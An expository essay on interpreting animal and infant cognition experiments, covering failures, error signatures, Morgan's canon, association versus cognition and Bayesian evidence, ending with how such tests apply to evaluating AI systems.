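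The same recipe also applies to abilities that don't involve other minds. A rook that avoids a trap may represent support, or only the look of the tubes in which food has fallen. A psychologist who says that an ape follows a rule about gaze is also inferring something unobserved from behaviour. The logical problem in its general form applies to every inference of this kind, so it can't be a reason to doubt mind-reading in particular.

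Seeing is unusually closely linked to one observable relation. In Bennett's example of the alarm call, the occasions for the call could differ in every respect except that each gave evidence of a predator. But when another animal sees something, there is nearly always a clear line from its eyes to the thing, so by Bennett's rule we should usually prefer the lower description. Lurz similarly says that seeing has too few observable signs for a mental state to be needed to connect them.

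The useful experiments are therefore those in which an animal has a direct line from its eyes to the food but can't see it, because it is blind or in the dark, or sees the food without a direct line, through a mirror. The ravens' peephole experiment partly does this, because there were no eyes present from which to draw a line. A test with a blind dominant would go further. If a subordinate learned to ignore the blind dominant's gaze, and then took food in front of a second animal whose blindness showed in a different way, it would need a rule about lines from eyes that work, and it is hard to say what "work" could mean there except that the eyes see.

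## What do failures and errors reveal that success does not?

Suppose someone ran the test with a blind dominant chimpanzee, and the subordinate still kept away from the food. This would not by itself show that chimpanzees don't understand seeing. The subordinate may not have noticed that its rival was blind, or it may have understood that its rival couldn't see and still been afraid of a larger animal that could hear it coming.

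Several processes can explain a pass on a test, and a failure has even more possible causes, because many things can stop an animal from showing an ability it has. Howard and Barron (2024), in *Understanding the limits to animal cognition*, argue that finding out what animals can't do matters as much as finding out what they can. They think several problems have discouraged this research, including that a negative result may only mean the task was a bad one, and that the field tends to publish positive and exciting results.

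### How an able animal can fail

An animal may fail a test because it can't perceive the difference it has to respond to. Most male marmosets can't tell red from green, while most females can. If an experimenter rewarded these small monkeys for choosing a red cup over a green one, most of the males would look like slow learners. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, a review of research on primates, notes that experimenters have avoided the problem by using yellow and blue, or black and white.

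Motivation is harder to control. In one experiment, marmosets took a very easy memory test with no delay, then a series of tests with delays, and then the easy test again. They did worse the second time, though still better than chance. They could presumably still remember what they had just seen, so they were probably making less effort. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* describes 200 pheasant chicks that tried three foraging tasks. Chicks that did well on one task did not consistently do well on the others. The review attributes this to motivation, though the tasks may also have required different abilities.

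Some animals fail because they can't resist an impulse, as Hershberger's chicks couldn't resist chasing the food cup. Olive baboons and long-tailed macaques were better at choosing the larger of two amounts with tokens than with raisins. They did as well with raisins as with tokens if the reward was a different food, so they could evidently judge the quantities. But capuchin monkeys did better with food than with tokens. Food makes an animal try harder but also makes it impulsive, so a precaution such as using tokens instead of food may help one species and hinder another.

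An animal can also fail a reasoning task because it has forgotten where the food is, but even a poor score on a memory test may not mean a poor memory. Marmosets and squirrel monkeys did better at remembering which container held food with nine containers than with two. A guess is right half the time with two containers but only 11% of the time with nine, so the monkeys may have bothered to remember only when guessing was unlikely to work.

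Finally, the animal may understand the task differently from the experimenter. When a person points to the container that holds food, chimpanzees often choose badly. In one experiment they did better when the person reached for the container as if to grab it, perhaps because they expect competition for food rather than help. However, the chimpanzees in that version also had to open a panel before choosing, which may have made them pay more attention.

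Removing an obstacle can make a test easier to pass for the wrong reason. Chimpanzees found the food much more often when the experimenter was already looking at the right container when the chimpanzees came in. They may simply have veered in the direction of the experimenter's gaze as they entered and ended up at the nearest container.

### Pigeons that needed twenty pecks

Obstacles like these may explain some apparent differences between species. In 1965 the psychologist M. E. Bitterman used the term "contextual variable" for a condition, such as hunger or a task's sensory demands, that affects an animal's performance but isn't part of the ability being tested. In 1985 Euan Macphail proposed that vertebrates other than humans don't differ in intelligence. Michael Colombo and Damian Scarf defend a milder version in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, and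 one of their main examples is a task called matching to sample.

In a matching task, a pigeon sees an item in the middle and has to choose the same item from the two on either side. With two items there are only four possible displays, few enough to memorise. Early experiments produced little good evidence that pigeons could match new items, although monkeys could. In one experiment that seemed to show pigeons could, birds trained with red and green did fairly well with yellow and blue. But pigeons treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so the test colours were barely new to the birds.

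Later experimenters varied how many times pigeons had to peck the middle item before the other two appeared. Birds that pecked once or not at all failed with new items, while those that pecked ten or twenty times succeeded. With twenty pecks, they did as well on new items as on old ones. The pecking probably led them to treat the middle item as separate instead of taking in the whole display at once.

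Colombo's team was then surprised that its own pigeons failed even with twenty pecks. It had trained them on two items, while the earlier team had used three. Three items make 12 displays (3 middle items × 2 wrong alternatives × 2 sides), which are harder to memorise than the four that two items make. With three items and twenty pecks, the pigeons did about as well as monkeys that had needed only two items and one response. Both species could match a new colour and a new shape but not two new shapes.

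As Macphail admitted, nobody can list every condition that might matter, so someone can always blame a species difference on an untested one. Colombo and Scarf answer that some conditions are far more plausible than others. The extra pecks and the third item may also have taught the pigeons the rule instead of revealing that they already knew it. Either way, the pigeons needed special arrangements that the monkeys did not. Colombo and Scarf accept this as a real difference, and suggest that animals differ in intelligence mainly in how much they depend on such arrangements. That difference is considerable if understanding should carry over to situations that look different.

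### The idealised human

Researchers often judge an animal's failure by comparing the animal with people. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), Buckner thinks they tend to overestimate the people. He coined "anthropofabulation" for the combined mistake of assuming that only a human level of an ability counts as having it and exaggerating what people typically do. People give careful reasons for things they did on a whim, and feel sure they remember events that never happened.

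Buckner's main example is the debate over whether chimpanzees know what others see. Povinelli's group holds that an animal has this kind of ability only if it can represent mental states in very different contexts. Yet Povinelli has conceded that people don't rely on such an ability in most everyday dealings with each other. By a similarly strict standard, the students who steered their sweets away from a harmless trap would have shown no understanding of traps.

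To correct this, Buckner draws on David Hume, who argued in 1739 that if people and animals share a mental operation, the same explanation must apply to both. Hume complained that philosophers credited the mind with a subtlety beyond animals, children and ordinary people. Buckner concludes that researchers should set the standard at what children and ordinary adults typically manage, and test both species fairly. Researchers often test them unfairly, for example by comparing captive chimpanzees tested by another species with children tested by their own, sometimes with a parent nearby. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* similarly argues that researchers make almost no attempt to select human and ape subjects in comparable ways. Chimpanzees with more experience of working with people have passed some of the tests that Povinelli's chimpanzees failed.

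None of this shows that animals have the disputed abilities, since they might also fail a fair test. Buckner also has no general answer to how old the children should be. Six-month-olds understand so little about other minds that animals would almost certainly match them, while no animal could match a twenty-year-old.

### Comparing errors

If people use shortcuts too, the fact that a person and an animal both passed a test is weak evidence that they think alike. Taylor (2015), in *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, argued that researchers should instead look for the limits, errors and biases typical of a particular process. Alex Taylor, Amalia Bastos, Rachael Brown and Colin Allen developed the idea in 2022. They call it signature testing, as opposed to success testing, in which the main question is whether the animal solves the problem.

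For example, suppose a monkey chooses between two dishes of raisins and usually takes the fuller one. It may be making a rough estimate of each number, or it may be keeping track of every raisin, which it can do only for up to three in a dish. Assume that its rough estimates vary from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 30% of the true number. Its accuracy with m raisins in one dish and n in the other, where m is larger, then depends on

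z = (m − n) / (0.3 × √(m² + n²))

For both two raisins against one and eight against four, z is 1.49, which corresponds to 93% correct on the normal curve. The example also assumes that a monkey that tracks each raisin is right 95% of the time within its limit and guesses when both dishes exceed it. The accuracy figures below are invented.

| Raisins in the two dishes | Rough estimates | Tracking each raisin |
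|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 93% | 95% |
| 2 and 3 | 82% | 95% |
| 4 and 8 | 93% | 50% |
| 8 and 12 | 82% | 50% |

A monkey that estimates quantities and one that tracks individual items would get nearly the same score if they only had to choose between one raisin and two, but they would make different errors on other pairs. The estimating monkey makes more mistakes when the numbers are closer in proportion, however large they are. The tracking monkey does well with small numbers, then suddenly has to guess when they get larger.

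In *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, Halina recommends studying errors, biases and limits. This is partly to avoid what Taylor's group calls the "not-A-then-B error", in which a researcher rules out simple association and concludes that the animal must reason as people do, overlooking the possibilities in between. Guillem, the rook that solved all four trap tubes, might have known that solid objects can't pass through each other but not that unsupported objects fall, since young children can grasp one without the other. A bird with only the first piece of knowledge should make its mistakes mainly on tasks where falling matters.

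### What monkeys and pigeons know about a list

Monkeys and pigeons can both learn to touch five items on a screen in a fixed order, from A to E, and both reach the same high level, so success on this task does not distinguish them. Experimenters then showed them two of the items at a time, which gives ten possible pairs. The monkeys did very well on all ten, but the pigeons did well only on pairs that included A or E. They were at chance on BC, BD and CD, as if they had learned only to start with A and finish with E.

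The monkeys' and pigeons' response times differed too. Monkeys took longer to touch the first item of a pair if it came later in the list, and longer to touch the second if more items lay between the two. One would expect this if they were running through the list in their heads. The pigeons' times showed neither pattern.

Until fairly recently, these results were among the best evidence that the two species handle order differently. But Colombo and Scarf suspected that the sudden switch to ten different pairs had disrupted the pigeons' performance. They trained four pigeons on a four-item list, then included four BC trials among 36 ordinary trials in each session. All four birds did very well over 16 BC trials. They evidently knew more about the middle of the list than their earlier errors suggested, although this result does not explain why pigeons' response times were flat. Test conditions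 can therefore produce misleading patterns of errors as well as misleading failures.

### Magic for jays and monkeys

An animal that makes a mistake sometimes knows more than one that doesn't. For *Exploring the perceptual inabilities of Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) using magic effects*, Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues (2021) performed three sleight-of-hand tricks for six jays that had learned to peck at the fist holding a worm. Eighty people also took part, according to The Conversation's *We performed magic tricks on birds*.

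In palming, the magician hides an object in one palm while pretending to pass it to the other hand. In the French drop, the other hand pretends to take the object with a hidden thumb but leaves it where it was. In the fast pass, the object does change hands, but too quickly to follow. People largely fell for all three tricks, but the jays fell only for the fast pass. ScienceAlert reports that when the movements were slow, the jays assumed the worm had stayed put unless they saw it move to the other hand.

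People fall for the French drop because they know what usually happens when a hand closes round an object. Jays have no hands and apparently don't have this expectation, so they were right because they lacked knowledge that people have.

Researchers later performed the French drop for eight capuchins, eight squirrel monkeys and eight marmosets. According to motoring.co.za's *Magicians can only fool monkeys with opposable thumbs*, the trick fooled the capuchins 81% of the time and the squirrel monkeys 93%, but the marmosets only 6%. Marmosets, unlike the other monkeys tested, can't bring the thumb round to meet the fingers. University of Cambridge's *Sleight of hand magic trick only fools monkeys with opposable thumbs* suggests the results differed because the monkeys anticipated only actions they could do themselves.

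The Independent reports that the marmosets chose the hand that had held the marshmallow at the start. This worked when the magician only pretended to pass the food across, so they would have seemed the cleverest if the trick had been treated as a test of keeping track of food. When the magician really did pass it, the capuchins and squirrel monkeys anticipated the transfer, and the marmosets missed out. The anatomical explanation remains uncertain because the three species differ in more than their thumbs. The marmosets' reliance on the starting hand is much clearer, because it accounts for both their success with the trick and their failure without it.

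### When error patterns mislead

Different processes can produce the same errors. People miss the fast pass partly because they see nothing for an instant whenever their eyes jump from one point to another. Birds see faster movements and depend less on such jumps, and Garcia-Pelegrin told Scientific American that he would therefore have expected them never to fall for the trick. They did, perhaps for some other reason. Similarly, a monkey would do worse when the quantities in two dishes were closer in proportion, whether it compared the number of raisins or only the total amount of food. The experimenter would have to vary the size of the raisins to tell which it was comparing.

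Even an exact percentage may fit two explanations. In one simple model, animals that have learned neighbouring pairs from a list and must choose between B and D treat the pair at random as BC, CD or BD. They choose B in the first case, avoid D and so choose B in the second, and guess in the third. They should choose B on 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 of trials, or 83%, which is close to how often many animals do. This model involves no mental list, but an animal with an imperfect memory for a list could score the same.

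The same process can also produce different errors in animals with different bodies, so different errors don't prove that the processes differ. If monkeys predict what a hand will do from what their own hands can do, marmosets may be using the same process as capuchins but lack the kind of thumb that leads capuchins to predict wrongly.

Fine patterns also take a lot of data to establish. With the invented figures for raisins, an experimenter would need very few trials to tell a monkey that is right 93% of the time from one that is guessing, but roughly 140 trials with each pair to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 93% and 82%. Over that many trials, a monkey may get bored or learn a new way of choosing. More animals would help, but many laboratories have only a handful, and those often have habits from earlier experiments.

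In a survey of 210 researchers described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about 90% agreed that replications are important and about 79% disagreed that the field performs enough of them. The typical respondent had published, or expected to publish, 80% of their own studies, and 29 said they had left some unpublished because the results were negative or uninteresting. Leaving out these results is particularly damaging to signature testing, which depends on a full record of failures.

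Repeating an experiment may not settle much either. Boyle (2021), in *Replication, uncertainty and progress in comparative cognition*, argues that replications in this field are often open to several interpretations. When one fails, researchers can blame a difference in the set-up, and the case of the pigeons and their twenty pecks suggests they could be right. Groups such as ManyPrimates now pool animals from many sites, which should make small differences easier to detect. It would also help if researchers published their predicted errors before running the experiment. With ten pairs of items and two kinds of response time to examine, they are likely to find some pattern by chance.

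## Which explanation should be preferred when both fit?

Sometimes an animal's successes and errors fit two explanations equally well, and nobody has yet run the experiment that would separate them. To choose between explanations in the meantime, many comparative psychologists have followed a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. The rule, known as Morgan's canon, is not to explain an action by "a higher psychical faculty" if one that stands "lower in the psychological scale" would do.

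Morgan's dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. A passer-by might have thought the dog understood latches, but Morgan knew that it had first lifted the latch by accident and had learned from that. He hardly needed his canon here, because he knew how the dog had learned, so the example supports the canon less than it seems to. The canon matters when nobody knows the animal's history, and using it then needs some other justification.

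### Is the lower explanation simpler?

The usual defence today, according to Marta Halina's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is parsimony, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation, all else equal. Morgan did not argue from simplicity. He wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", and thought it was generally simpler to explain an animal's behaviour as we would explain a person's. *Revisiting Morgan’s Canon* gives the example of a dog that avoids your eye after you catch it chewing your shoe. The simplest explanation is that the dog knows it did wrong. The conditioning account is more complicated, because it needs a history of scolding and cues that preceded the scolding, but it fits the experiments on the guilty look better.

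It is also unclear what makes one explanation simpler than another. Voudouris lists nine definitions of simplicity in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*. A process may count as simple because many species have it, because it evolved early, because it uses little energy, or because it needs little experience to work. These definitions often conflict. Conditioning, for example, is common among animals but takes a lot of experience. An animal that could work out what its rivals knew might need less experience to behave in the same way.

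In 2020, biologists reported that two Atlantic puffins, one in Wales and one in Iceland, had scratched themselves with sticks. Other researchers thought it simpler to assume that the birds had scratched themselves by accident while playing with the sticks or carrying them to a nest. Birds often play and scratch, but few species use tools. However, puffins already choose and handle nest material, so others could argue that using a tool required nothing new of them. Either explanation could be called simpler, but that isn't evidence of what the puffins were doing.

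Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, finds a similar conflict in the dispute over whether chimpanzees know what others see. Mind-reading looks simpler because a single idea of seeing would explain the results of many experiments, while a behaviour-reading explanation needs different rules for different experiments. But behaviour-reading looks simpler in another respect, because any one of its rules is less complex than an idea of seeing.

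### Evolution and anthropomorphism

Sara Shettleworth defends the canon by arguing that lower processes are widespread in nature, so an animal is more likely to be using one. Conditioning is widespread. Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, cites a survey by Euan Macphail that found it in fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Later experiments found blocking in insects, molluscs and flatworms.

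The philosopher Irina Meketa objects that this defence is circular, because researchers tend to accept an associative explanation whenever one fits and then cite the number of such explanations as evidence that association is common. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, adds that some researchers explain even standard conditioning experiments by richer kinds of information processing. Given these objections, we can still be fairly certain that most animals can learn by association, but not that a particular animal did so in a particular experiment.

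Shared ancestry can also be a reason to prefer the higher explanation. Humans and chimpanzees both comfort their young, and humans do so because they feel empathy. If chimpanzees do so for the same reason, empathy need only have evolved once, in a common ancestor. If they do so for some other reason, evolution must have produced two mechanisms for similar behaviour. Sober warns that human empathy makes chimpanzee empathy more likely, but not necessarily highly probable.

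The canon may instead protect researchers from anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in animals, as the admirers of Clever Hans did. But Fitzpatrick points out that a researcher without enough evidence can suspend judgement. Always favouring the lower explanation makes researchers more likely to miss abilities that animals have. And calling it a mistake in principle to credit an animal with reasoning assumes that only humans reason.

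*Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* is more tolerant of bias. It argues that comparative psychology gains most when researchers with opposite biases compete, so each has reason to follow a personal hunch. This would justify having some committed sceptics, but not a rule that every researcher should be one.

### Denying an ability or saying nothing about it

Fitzpatrick thinks defenders of the canon often have different rules in mind. Some behaviourists took it to ban all mental explanations of animal behaviour. Others use it to conclude that the lower process is at work whenever it fits the data. A weaker version only forbids accepting the higher explanation until the lower one has been ruled out, and the weakest just warns students to be careful.

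Sober distinguishes a "razor of silence" from a "razor of denial". If a learned association can explain a dog's behaviour, a researcher using the razor of silence reports the association and leaves open whether the dog also understands something, while one using the razor of denial adds that the dog understands nothing.

Denying that an animal understands needs evidence, even when association alone would explain its behaviour. Tobias Starzak, a critic of the canon whom Voudouris discusses, would compare "it associates and understands" with "it associates and does not understand", and neither is bound to be more probable. If a dog certainly forms associations and has a 70% chance of also understanding latches, the first claim has a probability of 0.7 and the second only 0.3. Two claims together can't be more probable than one of them alone, so "it associates" is never less probable than "it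 associates and understands", but "it associates" leaves open whether the dog understands.

 

Sober reads Morgan as denying the higher faculty, while Fitzpatrick finds that he sometimes only withheld judgement. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, reconstruct Morgan's argument for the canon, which most philosophers had considered fatally flawed. Morgan assumed that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces the behaviour, the higher one would bring no new advantage, so we should not expect it to have evolved.

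Clatterbuck and Sober think this is a good argument given Morgan's assumptions, but they mainly want to show where it belongs in his thinking, not to defend the canon. Even with both assumptions, the argument needs more than one experiment, because a lower faculty might be enough for a rook to solve a trap tube but leave it worse off in the rest of its life than a higher one would.

Fitzpatrick would replace Morgan's canon with a rule called evidentialism, which says that researchers should accept no explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence favours it over its rivals. Researchers can still use background knowledge. For example, a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for the fly to think about its own thoughts. That is a reason to doubt explanations of fruit fly behaviour that involve such thinking, and it doesn't depend on a general rule against higher explanations.

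### Association is not a null hypothesis

Some researchers defend the same preference in statistical terms, by calling association the null hypothesis. In a simple choice experiment, the null hypothesis is that the animal picks at random, which gives every result an exact probability. An animal guessing between two dishes has about a 2% chance of being right at least 15 times in 20, so a researcher who sees 15 correct choices has good reason to reject guessing.

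Association does not predict a specific level of performance. It is a claim about what caused the behaviour, and different versions of it predict anything from chance to near perfection. William Bausman and Marta Halina argued in 2018 that association is only a "pseudo-null" hypothesis. The mathematics and the design of the experiment justify giving a statistical null special treatment, but they don't justify treating association the same way. Bausman and Halina found a similar mistake in ecology, where researchers treated a simple model of how species come to live together as the null.

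Bausman and Halina also point out that failing to reject a real null hypothesis doesn't normally establish it. By the same reasoning, an experiment that can't rule out association doesn't show that the animal used association.

### A contender

Heyes thinks researchers should always consider an associative explanation but never prefer it by default. She uses "association-blindness" for failing to consider one at all, and "simple-mindedness" for assuming that one should be preferred whenever it fits.

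Her example of association-blindness is an otherwise careful experiment by Victoria Horner and colleagues. Six female chimpanzees took coloured tokens from a bucket and exchanged them for food. One colour earned a slice of banana for both the chooser and a partner next door, while the other earned a slice only for the chooser. The chimpanzees picked the colour that fed both more often when a partner was there, but chose at random when nobody was next door. Horner's team took this as evidence against the view that chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of others.

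Each chimpanzee heard the banana's paper wrapping rustle loudly just before eating, so the sound could have become rewarding in itself. The selfish token produced one burst of rustling and the generous token produced two, so a chimpanzee might have preferred the generous colour without caring whether its partner ate. With no partner, neither token produced a second rustle, so the chimpanzee had no reason to prefer either colour.

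Heyes concludes that someone should test whether the chimpanzees were responding to the rustling of the paper. An experimenter could play a recording of rustling from an empty room, or give the partner unwrapped banana, which is silent. If the sound attracted the chimpanzees, their preference should persist with the empty room and disappear with the silent banana. If they cared about their partners, the results should be the other way round.

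Few recent studies have examined associative learning in apes other than humans, so Heyes uses evidence from people. People who learn associations efficiently tend to score higher on intelligence tests, and blocking affects even people's sense of having caused a flash of colour on a screen. If association shapes human behaviour this much, it probably shapes the behaviour of chimpanzees too.

### What researchers say about the canon

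Philosophers who attack Morgan's canon assume that psychologists use it to choose between explanations. In a survey published in 2025, Voudouris and colleagues asked 220 comparative psychologists about the canon. Around half said that the canon, the distinction between association and cognition, or both were useful for designing control experiments. According to the encyclopedia entry, scientists did not seem to think of the canon as drawing that distinction. An editorial on the survey, *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), concludes that researchers still value the canon but apply it more flexibly than in the past.

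An earlier survey of 210 researchers (Farrar et al., 2021) found that over 70% considered the canon useful. Neither figure shows that researchers believe the lower explanation by default. A rule can help researchers think of controls without indicating which explanation is true, and Voudouris would use the canon in this way. Looking for a simpler explanation helps researchers find rivals they had missed, but they should not favour a rival because it is simpler.

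### How far one pass should move us

The alternative is to ask how strongly each explanation predicts the result. Bayes' rule turns the answer into a change in the odds:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | understanding) / P(result | association)

The last term is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an animal that understands has a 0.9 chance of passing a test, and one that has only learned an association has a 0.6 chance. The ratio for a pass is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. If the two explanations were equally probable beforehand, a pass changes the odds to 3 to 2 and raises the probability that the animal understands from 50% to 60%.

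A test separates the two explanations better when a learner with only the narrow association would rarely pass it. If that learner's chance of passing falls to 0.05, perhaps because the learned cue now points to the wrong answer, a pass is 18 times as likely under general understanding as under the narrow association.

| Test and result | If it understands | If it associates | Probability of understanding, from 50% |
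|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, pass | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Ordinary test, fail | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Sharper test, pass | 0.9 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Sharper test, fail | 0.1 | 0.95 | 10% |

On the ordinary test, a failure changes the odds much more than a pass does, provided that an animal with understanding would fail only one time in ten. Distraction, fear or a badly chosen task can easily make such an animal fail more often, and failure is then weaker evidence against understanding.

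Someone who favours the lower explanation can start from lower odds of understanding, such as 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. Passing the ordinary test raises that to 27%, while passing the sharper test instead raises it to 82%. A sceptic and a believer will therefore end up much closer after one good experiment than after one weak one.

It would take eight passes on the ordinary test to provide more evidence than a single pass on the sharper test, since 1.5 to the eighth power is about 26. Even that assumes the passes are independent. If an animal has learned a cue that works on the first test, it will probably pass the next seven for the same reason, and those passes will add almost no evidence.

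The figures are hard to justify. A sceptic who can invent a new association after every result can always claim that it predicted the result with a probability of 0.9, and then no pass would be evidence of understanding. Heyes therefore wants both explanations spelled out in enough detail to make different predictions. Researchers have to do this when they build computer models, but in a survey that Voudouris cites, only 75 of 319 animal behaviour researchers said they used them.

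### Helpers, hinderers and a bouncing climber

Research on human infants has the same difficulty, because infants can't explain their choices either. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character then pushed it up, and another pushed it down. Given a choice between the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants evaluate others by how they behave towards a third party.

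In 2012 Damian Scarf, Michael Colombo and colleagues pointed out that the climber bounced when it reached the top. Infants may enjoy bouncing and reach for whichever character they associate with it. Both explanations predicted a strong preference for the helper, so the 2007 result gave little reason to favour either. Scarf's team then changed when the climber bounced. When it bounced only after the hinderer had pushed it down, infants tended to choose the hinderer, and when it bounced after both the helping and the hindering, they had no clear preference.

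Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in Scarf's displays did not stay fixed on the top of the hill, so infants may not have realised that it was trying to get there. In experiments published in 2015, infants preferred the helper even when nothing bounced, as long as the climber looked uphill. If Hamlin is right, even infants who evaluate helpers had no reason to prefer one in Scarf's displays. Their choice of the hinderer would still be evidence that bouncing attracts infants, but not that they can't evaluate anybody.

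Thirty-seven laboratories then repeated the hill experiment together, and their analysis included 567 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. In the main condition, 49.3% of infants chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an object with no eyes or goal, 55.9% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

Numbers like these can count heavily against a specific prediction. Suppose exactly 150 of 300 infants choose the helper. That result is about 47 million times as probable if infants choose at random as if two in three prefer helpers. So a preference of that size almost certainly did not exist under the conditions the laboratories used. Infants might still evaluate helpers, since those tested may not have followed the scene. The null result also does not show what the 28 infants in 2007 were responding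 to.

### Chimpanzees that change their minds

In October 2025 Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that chimpanzees revise their choices according to the strength of the evidence. A chimpanzee received a clue that food was in one box and chose a box. It then received a clue pointing to another box and could change its choice. Seeing the food was a stronger clue than hearing something rattle.

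The researchers compared the chimpanzees' choices with those of simpler strategies. The order of the clues separates some of these.

| Strategy | Strong clue, then weak | Weak clue, then strong |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest clue | Switch | Switch |
| Keep the first choice | Stay | Stay |
| Follow the more striking clue | Stay | Switch |
| Weigh the evidence | Stay | Switch |

The chimpanzees tended to keep their first choice when the new clue was weaker and switch when it was stronger. That counts against the explanations that they just followed the latest clue or stuck with their first choice, but a chimpanzee that simply went for the more striking clue would have done the same.

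Further experiments addressed the possibility that the chimpanzees were only following striking clues. In one, they responded differently to a repeated clue than to a new one. In another, they became more willing to give up a choice after learning that the clue behind it had been misleading, for instance because a stone had made the rattling noise. The noise had been just as striking either way, so learning about the stone should not have affected a chimpanzee that only followed striking clues.

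This is a much stronger test than a single correct choice, because the researchers stated the rival strategies precisely enough for the results to prove them wrong. They conclude that chimpanzees represent their evidence and weigh it. A richer kind of association might still explain some of the results. An animal could learn from experience that sight predicts food better than sound does, and a stone that accounts for a noise could weaken the link between the noise and food, much as one cue can reduce another's associative strength. To compete with the researchers' explanation, this one would have to predict the results of all the experiments from one set of assumptions.

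### Does the distinction hold?

Associative and cognitive explanations may not be two distinct kinds. Buckner's *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and ‘Mere Association’* describes two ways psychologists have tried to separate them. One classifies models by their structure, counting those with rules and propositions as cognitive and those with links between nodes as associative. The other uses experimental tests that only a cognitive animal is supposed to pass. Buckner argues that neither approach is enough alone, partly because some recent models meet the criteria for both kinds. Researchers would have to use each approach to correct the other as they learn more.

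The macaques that learned ordered lists show how structure can mislead. Jensen and colleagues explained the animals' results by a mental list in which each item has a position, with some uncertainty. They admit that replacing "position" with "associative strength" could make the difference between the models merely verbal. The models still differ in how the animal acquires the values. Standard associative models require a reward close in time to the choice, and Jensen's team thinks the macaques' behaviour counts against that requirement.

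Defining an ability as whatever association can't explain also causes problems. *The irreconcilability of insight* notes that animal researchers treat insight as necessarily non-associative, while some psychologists think human insight comes from a series of associations in memory. If those psychologists are right, a person who suddenly solves a puzzle would not have insight by the standard researchers apply to crows.

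J. David Smith and colleagues would keep the distinction but use the word "associative" more narrowly. They study whether monkeys know when they are unsure. A monkey makes a risky choice about stimuli that become harder to tell apart, and it can decline to answer. It might decline the hardest ones because it senses its own uncertainty, or because those stimuli have led to penalties in the past. In some experiments, researchers held back rewards and penalties until the monkey had finished several trials, so that it could not easily link a result to any one stimulus. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports a consensus that low-level association can't fully explain such behaviour.

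A critic can still call the behaviour associative by treating the monkey's uncertainty as another cue. Smith's team objects that "associative" then rules nothing out, and proposes keeping the word for responses that stimuli trigger fairly automatically because of past reinforcement. This narrower definition would make associative explanations easier to test, but also easier to reject. If a rat stopped pressing a lever for pellets that had been paired with illness, its behaviour would no longer count as associative, even though many learning theorists would explain it by links between the lever, the pellets and illness.

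Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, suggests that the distinction between associative and cognitive processes reflects where hypotheses come from. Researchers borrow some hypotheses from human psychology and others from learning theory, then mistake the two sources for two kinds of process. That would explain why nobody has managed to define the boundary.

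Lind and Jon-And care less about the boundary than about which models predict behaviour. They argue that remembering exact sequences gives an animal far more to learn. An animal that distinguishes 10 stimuli has 10 situations to learn about if it remembers only the latest stimulus, but 1,000 if it remembers the last three in order. Finding useful sequences of actions can also take many attempts. With 10 possible actions and one rewarded sequence, an animal trying sequences at random would need about 1,000 attempts to find a sequence of three actions and 10 billion to find a sequence of ten.

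Association reduces this burden by letting an animal learn a sequence one step at a time. A gull that has eaten from a bag of crisps comes to find the bag rewarding, and then learns whatever behaviour gets it to a bag. Lind and Jon-And cite models of this kind that reproduce patterns in tool use, planning and social learning, as well as the trace model that fits the zebra finches' responses. They ask what value human-centred explanations have if other models predict animal behaviour more accurately.

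Two explanations can be compared by their predictions only if both make some, and many claims about understanding are too vague to make any. Johanni Brea, Nicola Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner modelled both kinds of explanation for birds that hide food. In one model, the bird replays memories of earlier visits to its stores and compares its present situation with them. In the other, successes and failures raise or lower its tendency to hide food in a place. Both models could account for the results of 28 experiments. The bird in the replay model remembers how hungry it was on each visit, so an experiment might separate the models by varying whether a bird's current hunger matches its hunger when it last found a store empty.

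## What have the same tests shown about AI systems?

Engineers can read every number inside an AI system, but they can't tell from those numbers whether the system has learned a general rule or many narrow ones. Some researchers have therefore borrowed tests from research on animals and infants.

AI developers usually report how many questions a system gets right on a standard test, called a benchmark. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 talk, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that these scores rarely predict what the system can do elsewhere, and that few researchers look for other explanations of a good score. She wants more debates about AI like the one psychologists had for years over whether infants liked the helpers or the bouncing. Voudouris and colleagues made a similar call in *Bringing comparative cognition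 approaches to AI systems* (2025). Meertens, Lee and Deroy add in *Just aware enough* (2026) that a test should suit the system's own surroundings, since a test that is fair to a crow may not be fair to an octopus.

Language models are harder to test than animals in one way, because the enormous amount of text they learn from may include the test and its answers. A pigeon's trainer knows which colours the bird has seen in the laboratory, but outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives an example from the foundation's own grid puzzles, which models receive as rows of digits. The prompt did not include the puzzles' colour code, yet Gemini 3 correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its written reasoning.

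Researchers can also ask a model to explain its answer, which they can't do with a rook. But the model has learned from many human explanations, so it may write a sensible one regardless of how it reached the answer.

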